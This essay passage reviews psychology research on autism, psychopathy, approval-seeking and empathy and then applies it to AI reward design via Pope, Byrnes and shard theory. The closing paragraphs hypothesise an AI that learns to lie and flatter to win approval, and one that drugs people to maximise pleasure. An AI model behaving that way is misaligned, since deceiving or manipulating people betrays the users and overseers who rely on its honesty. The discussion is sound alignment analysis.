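Researchers can test how much people want approval by looking for an audience effect, a change in behaviour caused by being watched. Hamilton and Lind (2016), in *Audience effects*, review evidence that people usually give more to charity in public than in private, and that children from about age five share more and steal less when they are watched.

Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. The observer wrote down their answers, supposedly because the computer was not recording. Non-autistic participants gave significantly more when the observer was present, while the observer made no difference to what autistic participants gave.

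The observer's presence did not affect the autistic participants' giving, but this was not because they failed to notice that someone was watching. In a separate task that required sustained attention and involved no donations, both groups did better with an observer present.

Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people lack the ability to consider what others think of them. Caltech, where some of the team worked, said in a statement that this ability "seems to be completely lacking". A later experiment shows that this conclusion was too strong. Cage and colleagues, in *Reputation management* (2013), had 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults donate to a charity and to a person, both alone and while being watched. For half the participants, the observer was also the person receiving the money and would later have a chance to give some back.

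Autistic participants again gave no more to the charity when someone watched. But when the observer could return the favour, they gave that observer more, though the increase was smaller than in the non-autistic group. Someone who could not think about reputation would have had no reason to do this. Cage and colleagues suggest that autistic people can manage their reputation but expect less in return. Each half of the experiment included only about ten autistic people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

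Other ways of seeking approval show a similar pattern. Hamilton and Lind describe an experiment by Chevallier and colleagues in which non-autistic children aged 12 to 15 rated a picture more highly if they thought the person hearing their rating had drawn it, but autistic children did not flatter the person in this way. In an experiment by Scheeren and colleagues, however, autistic children described themselves more favourably after learning what their audience wanted to hear, although they were less strategic than other children.

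A weak audience effect need not come from weak reward. *Being watched* explains that managing a reputation requires people both to infer what others think of them and to care about it. Hamilton and Lind lean towards a difference in theory of mind, because in imaging studies, people being watched more consistently show activity in areas involved in thinking about minds than in areas involved in motivation. This suggests that audience effects depend on theory of mind, but it does not show that a difference in theory of mind explains the weaker effect in autism. Cage's result points towards reward instead, because the prospect of getting something back was enough to change what autistic participants did. If theory of mind is the cause, the difference lies in how people learn about and read one another (L in Pope's scheme), and autistic people's reward for approval may be ordinary.

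The average may also hide people who care a great deal about approval. Around 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of other people's judgment. People with this disorder usually react more strongly to an audience, but Hamilton and Lind knew of no study that had tested audience effects in autistic people who have it.

### Refusing money from a bad cause

In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested whether people will donate money to do good and whether they will give it up to avoid doing harm. They recruited 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic Brazilians aged 14 to 25, with average IQs of 100 and 105 respectively.

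Each participant lay in a scanner and accepted or refused 256 offers. In half of them, accepting cost the participant between 1 and 8 reais and gave between 4 and 32 to a charity for children's education. In the other half, accepting earned the participant between 1 and 8 reais and also gave between 4 and 32 to an organisation that proposed to clean the streets by exterminating stray animals. Refusing an offer gave neither side anything. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen offer at the end, so any decision could affect real money.

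Before the scan, participants met a person who would watch some of their choices from the control room. A picture of eyes on the screen meant this person could see the choice, and a padlock meant the choice was private.

Hu and colleagues counted a choice as moral if the participant accepted an offer that helped the charity or refused one that funded the extermination. Being watched raised the odds of a moral choice by 16% among non-autistic participants, a small effect that would move someone from 50% moral choices to about 54%. Among autistic participants the odds fell by 7%, which was not a significant change. The effect of being watched differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.034), but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers estimated the effect for each person with a mathematical model of the choices (p = 0.080).

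Autistic participants accepted about 60% of the charity's offers, which was not significantly different from the non-autistic group. They refused more than 85% of the bad cause's offers, and in private their odds of refusing were about 64 times those of non-autistic participants. The standard error on that estimate is so large that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to more than 1,000. When someone was watching, the difference between the groups was smaller and not significant.

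Refusing cost participants less than two US dollars. Even so, autistic participants cannot have refused in order to impress the observer, because they refused just as firmly when the padlock was on the screen.

It is harder to say what did move them. The model described the value of an offer from the bad cause as:

value = α × own money + β × money for the cause

For non-autistic participants, α averaged 0.9 and β averaged −4.9, compared with −9.3 and −11.5 for autistic participants. Taken literally, this means that autistic participants found an offer worse the more they stood to earn from it. Hu and colleagues suggest that autistic participants judged the consequences more severely and adopted a rule of never serving the cause. But the equation has no term for refusing regardless of the amounts. If someone turns down everything from the organisation on principle, the model can fit those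 choices only by making α and β strongly negative. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether autistic participants disliked tainted money, followed a fixed rule or felt strongly for the animals.

Hu and colleagues also considered whether autistic participants had repeated the same answer out of habit. They thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same people were flexible about the charity. The groups did not differ in how much they said they disliked the bad cause, but that comparison is uninformative. Every autistic participant gave the cause zero out of ten and the non-autistic average was 0.3, so the ratings had no room to show stronger dislike among autistic participants.

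### Motives when nobody is watching

If a man gives to charity only for his reputation, he should stop when nobody can find out. If he gives the same amount in private, something else must account for it. The same reasoning applies to non-autistic people. *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) cites recent studies in which people who were already inclined to help others did not change their behaviour when observed.

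The autistic participants in these experiments therefore seem to have had a motive that did not depend on being seen. They were not necessarily more generous, since a person who gives little may give equally little with or without an audience. In the study by Lin and colleagues, autistic adults gave less to charity overall than non-autistic adults.

Hamilton and Lind point out that participants in a laboratory know an experimenter will look at their data even when they act in private, so the comparison is between being watched closely and being watched less.

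In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes hypothesizes that Approval Reward can come from imagining what others would think, and that people can be moved by how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus. Someone who refuses dirty money when she is alone might be imagining what her grandmother would think. Behaving the same in private would therefore rule out that a person is calculating who will find out, but not that approval helped to form her conscience.

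Even with these qualifications, the experiments provide some of the best evidence about motives, which are the hardest to observe of the four things that "values survive" could mean. They suggest that autistic people's good conduct does not depend on a current wish to be admired. They do not show whether it comes from concern for others, attachment to a rule or both.

### Recognising distress and feeling for it

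People often say that autistic people lack empathy, but "empathy" covers several different responses. Suppose a woman's brother says he is fine after losing his job. She might fail to notice that he is upset. She might notice and not care, or notice and be so upset herself that she leaves the room. Or she might notice, feel for him and want to help. Only this last response includes empathic concern.

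In *Dissociation of Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Adults with Asperger Syndrome*, Dziobek, Rogers and colleagues (2008) measured how well people recognize others' feelings separately from how much concern they feel. They showed autistic and non-autistic adults photographs of people in emotional situations, then asked what each person was feeling and how much concern the participant felt for that person. The autistic adults were worse at identifying the feelings but reported about as much concern. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so a moderate difference in concern could easily have gone undetected.

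Measuring bodily reactions avoids some of the problems of self-report. Blair (1999), in *Psychophysiological responsiveness to the distress of others in children with autism*, measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating when a person is aroused. Autistic children, like the comparison children, reacted more strongly to pictures of people in distress than to neutral pictures. This shows that the distress affected them, but not that they wanted to relieve it, because a child who wants to get away from a crying person will also sweat.

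Sympathy can lead people to withdraw. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that someone pained by a friend's suffering can end that pain either by helping the friend or by looking away and thinking about something else. Someone whose reaction is very strong may find looking away the only bearable choice. A woman who feels the kind of personal distress that Patil measured might leave the room when her brother starts to cry because she is too upset to stay, and he could reasonably but wrongly conclude that she did not care.

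### How much alexithymia explains

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying their own emotions, which may also make them respond less to other people's. In *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) combined earlier studies and estimated that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5% of non-autistic people.

Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010) tested the role of alexithymia in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism*. They scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic adults while another person in the room received painful stimulation to the hand. They measured activity in the left anterior insula, a region that is active when people are in pain and when they know someone else is. Participants with more severe alexithymia had a weaker response there to the other person's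 pain, whether or not they were autistic. After the researchers accounted for alexithymia, the response did not differ between the autistic and non-autistic groups.

Different rates of alexithymia could explain why some studies find less empathy in autistic groups. Suppose that alexithymia lowers a person's score for empathic concern by 0.8 standard deviations and that autism itself has no effect. If 50% of the autistic group and 5% of the non-autistic group have alexithymia, the autistic group's average will be 0.36 standard deviations lower (0.45 × 0.8). A researcher who did not measure alexithymia would probably attribute the difference to autism.

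The wider literature gives less support to the idea that autistic people's concern for others is typical. *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective* (Song, Nie and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found that, on average, autistic participants reported less empathic concern and more personal distress than non-autistic participants. Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires in which people rate, for instance, how often they have tender feelings towards people less fortunate than themselves. As with reports of envy, alexithymia may lower the scores more than it lowers the feeling itself.

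Controlling for alexithymia is the right way to find out whether autism by itself reduces empathy, but it is less clearly right for testing how robust human values are. If half of autistic people have alexithymia, and alexithymia weakens their concern for others, then those people differ in the reward that seems most relevant to moral values, whether clinicians attribute the difference to autism or to alexithymia. They would therefore be an informative group to study.

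Many autistic people seem to have ordinary empathic concern, though a minority probably have less. Differences in recognising what others feel appear larger and more consistent than differences in caring about it.

### The contrast with psychopathy

Psychopathy comes close to the reverse pattern. People with psychopathy are often skilled at working out what others think but are indifferent to their suffering. Philosophers have discussed this contrast at length, and James Blair did much of the early experimental work on both autism and psychopathy.

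In *Theory of mind in the psychopath* (1996), Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders understood characters' thoughts and intentions in short stories about as well as other offenders did. In *The psychopathic individual* (1997), he and his colleagues again measured skin conductance and found that psychopathic offenders reacted less than other offenders to pictures of people in distress, but similarly to threatening pictures. The autistic children in his 1999 study, by contrast, had reacted to distress.

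Blair also gave offenders the moral–conventional test, in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). Unlike autistic children, psychopathic offenders largely failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. They treated breaches of convention as wrong whatever the rules said, perhaps because prisoners have reason to look strict about rules. Blair had expected them to make the opposite error and treat harmful acts as breaches of convention.

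In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would not make them look virtuous. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. If that result is right, people with little concern for others can recognise the same wrongs as everyone else but lack a reason to mind them, and an acceptable score on the moral–conventional test is weak evidence that someone has that reason.

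These experiments compared psychopathic adults with other prisoners, and autistic children with other children. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) examined both conditions in a single study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Some had psychopathic tendencies, some were autistic, some had conduct problems but no psychopathic tendencies, and some had none of these. The boys reported how much they would feel in various situations and how much they would care about the victims of their own aggression. They also did tasks that required working out what other people were thinking. The table compares each of the first three groups with the boys who had none of these conditions.

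| | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Conduct problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for victims | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Fear | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Working out others' thoughts | Similar | Lower | Similar |

The boys with conduct problems alone reported ordinary concern, so bad behaviour in general does not explain the low concern of the boys with psychopathic tendencies. The results rely on what the boys said about themselves. An autistic boy may have learned that he is supposed to care about victims, and a boy with psychopathic tendencies may enjoy saying that he does not. The groups described as "similar" did not differ significantly, but they were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

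### Which rewards values may depend on

The natural inference is that moral values can persist when people enjoy company less, and perhaps when they want approval less, but not when they lose concern for others. Autistic people who find company less rewarding still value care and fairness. People with psychopathy may enjoy company and understand others well, yet treat them badly. On this view, premise 4 is false, because autism mostly leaves empathic concern intact, and this concern could explain why the values are shared.

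The comparison between autism and psychopathy is uneven, however, because the average reduction in social reward in autism is about a third of a standard deviation, while clinicians diagnose psychopathy only in extreme cases. Nobody would find a man's values remarkable if his empathic concern were only that far below average. We also don't know what values a child would develop if born with no pleasure in company at all. The contrast may therefore partly reflect the size of the changes as well as which reward has changed.

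Psychopathy, too, alters more than concern for others. The boys with psychopathic tendencies also reported less fear, and a child who fears little may learn less from punishment. Many people with psychopathy had violent or neglectful childhoods. Any of these could contribute to how they treat others.

Approval may matter more for some values than for others. If people adopt their group's norms partly to earn approval, a weaker wish for approval should weaken loyalty and respect for authority before it weakens care. That fits the slightly lower binding scores of autistic adults and their reluctance to lie for a group, but it is hard to reconcile with autistic children's severe judgments about eating soup with a fork, since table manners are a clear example of a norm people follow for approval.

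A better test would measure the three rewards separately in the same people, autistic and non-autistic, and see which predicts what they value and do. If empathic concern predicted care for others and enjoyment of company did not, that would support the inference directly. The most informative participants would be people who take little pleasure in company but differ in how much they mind when someone else is hurt.

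## What philosophers have concluded about empathy and moral agency

Philosophers have used the contrast between autism and psychopathy to revisit an old dispute about moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be held responsible for one's actions. David Hume thought morality is based on feeling for others, which he called sympathy and most modern writers call empathy. Immanuel Kant thought it is based on respect for a moral law that anyone can work out by reasoning and that forbids acting on principles not everyone could follow. If a woman helps a crying neighbour, Hume's account is that his crying moves her, while Kant's is that she sees his distress as a reason for anyone to help.

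If Hume was right, we would expect people who feel less for others to have weaker moral values. On Kant's view, their values might survive large changes in what they find rewarding, as long as they could still reason.

### Kennett's argument

Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that autism supports Kant. Her argument runs as follows:

- People with psychopathy lack moral concern, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy.
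- Autistic people lack empathy too.
- Some autistic people are nevertheless conscientious moral agents.
- So a lack of empathy can't explain why people with psychopathy lack moral concern, and moral agency doesn't require empathy.

The two claims about autism would be enough to show that moral agency doesn't require empathy. The claim about psychopathy matters because psychopathy had seemed the best evidence that moral agency does require it. Kennett therefore needed another difference between the two groups, and proposed "reverence for reason". In her view, autistic people can treat other people's interests as reasons, just as they treat their own, even when they find it hard to tell what those interests are. *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes her description of some autistic people as "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". She limited her argument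 to autistic people whom clinicians then called high-functioning.

Mara Bollard (2013) explains in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* that much of Kennett's evidence is autobiographical. Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist, had built up a mental library of how people behave, like a collection of videotapes, and replayed it until she could predict what someone would do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could see that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett took this as a sign of an explicit concern to do the right thing that did not depend on empathy.

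### Whether autistic people lack empathy

Kennett used "empathy" to mean imagining oneself in another person's position and feeling their emotion as a result. Bollard objects that people can respond to someone's distress without being good at imagining that person's thoughts. The experiments on empathic concern and psychopathy support her, since autistic people more often have difficulty reading others, while people with psychopathy read others well but care less about them. The two groups therefore don't share a single lack of empathy, so comparing them doesn't hold empathy constant.

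One of Bollard's examples is a 1992 experiment by Sigman and colleagues. A parent showed a child how to use a toy hammer, then pretended to hit a finger and showed pain without using words. Autistic children were much less likely than other children to pay attention to the parent's distress. According to Bollard, those who noticed it responded emotionally as often as the other children.

Shaun Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, adds that autistic children offered comfort as often as the other children, but that few children in any group did. The experiment could therefore have missed a real difference, though it shows that some autistic children try to comfort a parent.

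Nichols uses this result to separate basic concern from perspective-taking, which means imagining how things seem to someone else. He proposes that people have a Concern Mechanism. When someone recognises that another person is in distress, the mechanism produces a feeling that motivates them to help, and they don't need to imagine the other person's beliefs or wishes. Nichols cites a 13-month-old, years too young to pass a false-belief task, who offered a sad-looking adult his own favourite doll. The child had a poor idea of what comforts adults, but he seems to have understood that this adult was sad and to have wanted to help.

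Nichols argues that people don't always help just to end their own discomfort, though a sceptic might say that such children only want to stop an unpleasant noise. He relies on experiments in which Daniel Batson and his colleagues had people watch someone apparently receiving electric shocks. Participants could offer to take some of the shocks. Some had been told they would have to keep watching, while others knew they could soon stop. Participants who felt little concern helped much less often if they could stop watching, as we would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. Those who felt more concern helped about equally often in both conditions. Stopping wouldn't have satisfied them, because they would still have known that the person was suffering.

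Nichols thinks that moral judgment requires both concern and knowledge of which harms count as wrong. A dentist causes pain without doing wrong, and earthquake victims may be in terrible distress although nobody has wronged them. Autistic people's success on the moral–conventional test suggests that they generally have this knowledge too.

If Bollard and Nichols are right, autism doesn't show that people can be moral without feeling for others. Grandin is a poor example for Kennett in any case, because Sacks, the neurologist who interviewed her, found that she reacted at once to stories of violence and pain. To support her argument, Kennett would need an example of someone who feels little empathic concern and still takes other people's interests seriously, even when this conflicts with their own. Some autistic people with alexithymia may fit that description, and so may some non-autistic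 people, but a diagnosis of autism isn't enough to identify them.

### What psychopathy can show

Kennett's claim that people with psychopathy lack moral concern is the least disputed part of her argument, but it is partly true by definition. Bollard notes that clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by a lack of empathy and remorse. So finding that people with the diagnosis feel little for others and treat them badly can't show that one causes the other.

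Philosophers also disagree about what is missing in psychopathy. Richard Holton's lecture notes, *Autism and Sociopathy* (2009), set out two possible explanations for the contrast between autism and psychopathy. The first is that both groups understand morality equally well but only autistic people are motivated by it, possibly because they have internalised Kantian rules. The second is that both groups have similar empathic responses but only autistic people understand that moral wrongs differ from breaches of convention. The second explanation conflicts with the evidence that people with psychopathy respond less to distress. The first is more plausible, although concern for others could explain the motivation just as well as Kantian rules.

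### Whether autistic people are moral agents

Other philosophers have denied that autistic people are full moral agents. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), an essay by an autistic author, describes several versions of this view. Deborah Barnbaum excluded autistic people from the moral community, while Nathan Stout made the milder claim that they struggle with the finer features of moral judgment. The usual argument is that acting well requires knowing what is good for other people, which requires empathy. The essay argues that the evidence that autistic people lack empathy is weak and rests on prejudiced assumptions about autism.

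The essay also describes a "double moral agency problem", modelled on Milton's double empathy problem. If non-autistic people often misunderstand what autistic people need, then by Barnbaum's standard their moral agency is incomplete too. This is a strong objection to using mutual misunderstanding to exclude only one group from full moral agency. But misunderstanding can still cause harm. Bollard describes Jerry, an autistic 14-year-old who walked ten miles back to a hotel without telling his family. They searched for him all day, and he hadn't realised they would worry. Given Sinclair's distinction between not understanding and not caring, Jerry's mistake is no evidence that he didn't care.

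Some philosophers also question whether autistic people's motives are moral. According to slides from a 2018 talk at Autscape, a conference organised by autistic people, David Shoemaker suggests that autistic people may want to follow the rules they were taught more than to do what is right. He concludes that they aren't accountable for their actions. The speaker thought this conclusion seemed wrong. Michael Slote, who bases ethics on empathy, similarly thinks Kennett's examples look more like attempts to fit in or please people than genuine moral motivation (quoted in Julia Driver's *Caring and Empathy*, 2010).

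Both suspicions could be true of particular people, autistic or not. But neither fits well with autistic children's answers on the moral–conventional test, or with the finding that autistic participants refused money from a bad cause when nobody was watching. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* concludes that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others are right to hold them accountable.

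Claire Field (2021), in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, argues that people should judge an agent by what they can reasonably expect of that agent, without requiring everyone to respond to the same moral reasons. When Sacks first visited Grandin after a long journey, she didn't notice that he was tired and thirsty, and offered him nothing to drink. On Field's view, this needn't count against Grandin if his tiredness was hard for her to see. It might count against her if he had told her he was thirsty.

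### More than one source of moral concern

In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith ask whether autism challenges Hume's view. Driver reports that they summarize the problem as four claims that can't all be true: (1) empathy is the only source of morality, (2) people without empathy should have no morality, (3) autistic people lack empathy, and (4) autistic people have a sense of morality. Kennett rejects the first claim. Slote thinks autistic people either have empathy or lack true moral motivation.

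De Vignemont and Frith question whether autistic people lack the kind of empathy that morality requires, and whether following rules amounts to moral understanding. They use a distinction from their earlier paper, *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (2005). A man takes an egocentric stance towards his sister when he thinks of her in relation to himself, for example as someone who is angry with him, and an allocentric stance when he thinks of her independently of himself, for example as someone with worries of her own. De Vignemont and Frith suggest that the two stances are disconnected in people with Asperger syndrome.

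If so, someone might know in general that broken promises hurt people, yet fail to see that a promise he has just broken has hurt his sister. His answers to a researcher's questions about promises would then suggest a fuller understanding than he has in daily life. Conversely, he might comfort his sister readily but have no general principle about promises. The distinction is a hypothesis about how people think of one another, and it doesn't imply that autistic people follow rules without caring why.

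In *Varieties of moral agency*, Victoria McGeer (2008) rejects the idea that morality has a single emotional source. According to Driver, McGeer distinguishes three kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern with one's place in the social order, and concern with one's place in a larger, "cosmic" order. McGeer thinks that a strong desire for order underlies many autistic people's attachment to rules. Since this desire is an emotional disposition, Hume could be right that morality depends on feeling, even if the feeling isn't always empathy. Autistic and non-autistic people could then reach similar values by relying on the three concerns to different degrees.

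The theory fits some of the evidence. Autistic adults give slightly less weight to authority and loyalty, as they might if they cared less about their place in the social order. Autistic children judge harmless breaches of convention severely, which could reflect a stronger concern for order in general. But they also accept unequal splits more readily than other children do, which a love of order doesn't obviously explain. Because the theory combines three concerns in unknown proportions, it can fit many results after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure each concern separately and use those measurements to predict a person's judgments.

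A desire for order isn't necessarily moral, either. Someone who can't bear to see books shelved out of order may be indifferent to injustice. Kennett's response to McGeer, *Reasons, Reverence, and Value* (2008), appeared in the same book. A Kantian can argue that a desire for order becomes moral only when the person wants an order in which everyone's interests count. That desire would be very close to reverence for reason, and the remaining disagreement would mostly be about whether to call it an emotion.

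### What Hume and Kant can each keep

Driver thinks Hume's followers can accept autistic people as moral agents without much difficulty. She distinguishes catching another person's emotion from caring what happens to that person. A doctor deciding whom to treat first after a disaster has to suppress much of what she might feel, or she would be too overwhelmed to help anyone. She can still care deeply about her patients. On Driver's account, autistic people care about others' suffering and happiness but may lack information about what would help.

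Driver adds that moral agents must be able to assess their own caring. Hume believed that animals feel sympathy but can't judge whether it is biased. A woman who notices that she is favouring a friend's job application can correct for it, partly because she cares about being someone who treats applicants fairly. Driver calls this caring about caring, and sees no reason to think autistic people lack it.

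Bollard defends a version of Kant that also gives feeling a role. Kant thought people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and that they should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. Compassion can draw someone's attention to a need they would otherwise overlook, and reason can then determine what they ought to do about it. Bollard agrees with Kennett that respect for the moral law is necessary, but denies that it is sufficient.

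Once each side makes these concessions, autism gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Both can say that autistic people have feelings for others and can reason about what to do. They disagree about whether reason can motivate someone without any prior desire, and studies of autistic people haven't tested that.

### The same commitment from different motives

Bollard points out that at least three motives could explain why Sinclair touched the grieving person. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was morally right, as Kennett thinks, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or to comfort that person. Sinclair could also have had more than one of these motives.

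The motives would lead to different acts in other situations. If the local custom were to leave mourners alone, a person who wanted to behave normally would walk past. Someone who wanted to do right might also walk past if a trusted teacher had convinced them that comforting strangers was wrong. A person moved by compassion might comfort the mourner despite the custom and the teacher, but overlook thousands starving in a country they never think about.

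Compassion also varies with who is suffering. In another of Batson's experiments, participants who could easily stop watching were more likely to take electric shocks in someone's place if they believed that person shared their attitudes. A commitment to treating everyone's interests alike would guard against this bias. The autistic adults who gave more money to people they barely knew may have had such a commitment, though their reasons are unknown.

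*Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that feedback from others helps people respond to moral reasons, but that non-autistic people depend on it so strongly that a bad social environment can corrupt them. Suppose everyone in an office falsifies safety records and teases anyone who objects. An employee who relies on colleagues to tell her what is acceptable may soon join in, while one who consistently applies the rule against falsification may not. The paper suggests that this kind of consistency can protect autistic people. But an employee who applies rules this way might be slower to change her mind if the rule were harmful and her colleagues had good reasons for breaking it.

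If several motives can support the same value, the value may survive when one of them weakens. Someone who takes little pleasure in company may still be kind out of compassion, and someone with little compassion may still keep promises out of respect for other people's claims. Values would then be robust to some changes in innate reward, but a change that weakened every motive supporting a value could still destroy it.

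Two people's values can look the same for a long time even if they have different foundations. Two neighbours may both be honest for forty years, one because she hates to see people hurt by lies and the other because he believes that lying is always wrong. They might first discover the difference when a violent man asks them where his wife is hiding, because only the first neighbour would be willing to lie to him.

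## From human variation to an AI with a different reward function

Pope and Byrnes drew different conclusions about AI from the variation in people's innate rewards. Pope, reasoning from the example of people blind from birth, concluded that human values survive such variation. Byrnes concluded that competence survives it, which is less reassuring because it suggests that an AI could be very capable without caring about anyone.

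### Competence without the usual social drives

Byrnes made his point in an online discussion with Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI. Cannell believed that a few simple drives explain most of what people do, mainly curiosity and empowerment, a drive to keep many options open. For example, a child who discovers how much depends on her parents' moods will try to influence them, and Cannell thought the adult wish for status grows out of this. Byrnes thought that pride, guilt, revenge and the sense of fairness come from a larger set of innate reactions, and that an AI could invent a better solar cell without any of them. As evidence, he cited the "huge variation" in social drives between neurotypical people, sociopaths and autistic people, and the fact that people in all three groups can be clever and achieve difficult things.

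| | Pope | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between people | Visual reward | Social drives |
| What stays much the same | Values | Competence |
| What this suggests about AI | Its reward function need not be exact | It could be very capable without human social drives |

Both inferences could be correct. But if Byrnes is right, a designer might not be able to tell from the AI's performance that its reward function had produced bad values.

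Byrnes's inference also requires less evidence than Pope's. One brilliant engineer with almost no concern for others is enough to show that engineering doesn't require such concern. Pope's argument requires values to stay similar in nearly everyone whose rewards differ, because a designer wants to know that a slightly wrong reward will be safe, and one or two people whose values stayed similar can't establish that.

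The word "huge" fits psychopathy better than autism, where the average difference in social reward is about a third of a standard deviation. Later in the discussion, Byrnes himself said that people's innate drives vary only modestly, even counting psychopaths and autistic people. He was comparing human drives with those a programmer could write, which might include a reward for making paperclips.

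Steven Byrnes doesn't share Pope's optimism about values. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he writes that giving 1,000 different reward functions to a brain-like learner could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of desires and moral intuitions. These learners might all behave alike at first, because money, knowledge and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Nobody has built such a learner, so this is a prediction from theory.

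Byrnes also told Cannell to distrust any argument about AI that works only for neurotypical people, such as the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that it should act honourably. Byrnes replied that some sociopaths understand honour very well but aren't moved by it. He thinks people consult their innate social drives when they reason about right and wrong, so a mind without those drives could follow the same reasoning and not care about the answer. Kennett's "reverence for reason" would be a counterexample if it could exist without any such drive, but the autistic people she described probably had ordinary concern for others.

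Cannell conceded that altruism needs its own innate circuitry, and thought this circuitry was probably more fragile than the general drive to learn. So on both men's views, designers would have to build concern for others into an AI deliberately. Cannell was more hopeful mainly because he expected an AI to absorb its goals from human culture.

### Values learned from crude rewards

In 2022, Pope and another AI researcher, Alex Turner, proposed shard theory, an account of how values form. In their account, genes supply a general learning process and some crude rewards, and people develop their values through experience. When a toddler has enjoyed juice many times, part of what she has learned becomes active whenever juice is nearby or on her mind, and pushes her towards plans for getting juice. Pope and Turner call this learned part a shard. Other shards push her towards other things, such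 as her sister's company, and she tends to carry out the plan that her shards most strongly support. On this account, she comes to want juice and her sister's company rather than reward itself.

They argue that the rewards must be crude, partly because genes can't refer directly to a concept that each brain learns for itself. This means genes can't specify a fear of death. Byrnes's account of sympathy also has to solve this problem.

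Even if crude rewards are enough to produce human values, it doesn't follow that their details matter little, because a crude reward may still be indispensable. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* describes evidence that the innate human face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. We can't tell from the detector's crudeness whether an infant without it would still learn about faces, since they are all around her, or would spend her first months looking at something else.

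Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. His evidence was heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Miller cited a combined analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which heritability averaged 0.49. For political values it is about 0.4, and he also listed moral intuitions, justice sensitivity and religious belief as heritable. Growing up in the same home usually explained much less of the variation between people. Heritability can also rise with age. For intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that it also rose for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. Miller argued that if genes only set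 up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

Turner answered a similar objection by arguing that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution can hardly have written mathematics into the genes. Genes might instead affect how quickly a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. Political attitudes could work the same way. Someone born with a strong disgust reaction might lean towards one party without having a gene for that party. Early differences can also grow with age, as when a child who enjoys arguing seeks out more arguments. This seems a good defence of shard theory.

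The evidence on heritability supports the idea that values are robust less well. If the heritability of political values is 0.4, a person one standard deviation above average in the inherited influences on those values will, on average, be √0.4, or about 0.63, standard deviations above average in the values themselves. This is roughly two to three times the difference in binding values between autistic and non-autistic adults. Inherited differences evidently shift some values, though researchers can't yet tell how much of the shift comes from rewards (R in Pope's scheme) and how much from learning (L).

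Heritability also doesn't measure how much people differ. In a country where everyone hated cruelty and differed only slightly in how much, that difference could be 80% heritable and still be harmless. Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with values that vary within a narrow and acceptable range. Twin studies can't show what lies outside that range, which an AI designer would want to know.

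### Byrnes's truth-seeking AI

Pope hopes that the reward function needn't be exact, while Byrnes has spent years trying to work out what it should contain. His 2026 proposal, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, starts from a frightening scenario in which researchers have built a powerful AI that learns much as a brain does but has no concern for people, and they ask him what reward function to give it.

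Byrnes would include versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward in the AI's reward function, and leave out the pleasure humans take in an enemy's suffering. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He hopes that Approval Reward would restrain the AI by giving it pride in virtues such as honesty and respect for other people's wishes.

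Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends love wine. They warm to him when he talks about it, and eventually he feels proud of his knowledge even when he is alone. On the "desire-first" route, Bob himself loves drinking wine, so other enthusiasts seem exciting to him. He begins to admire them and takes pride in being someone they would approve of. Byrnes suspects that Bob's own enjoyment also affects how he imagines other people's feelings, but is unsure how.

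For an AI, Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Suppose programmers make an AI want the approval of a man called Hugh. They can choose Hugh, but they can't control which of the AI's behaviours he approves of. Hugh might approve of an honest answer one day and a flattering falsehood the next. The AI's successes have only Hugh's expressed approval in common, so it may learn to get approval by any means, including lying. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how an answer seems to him.

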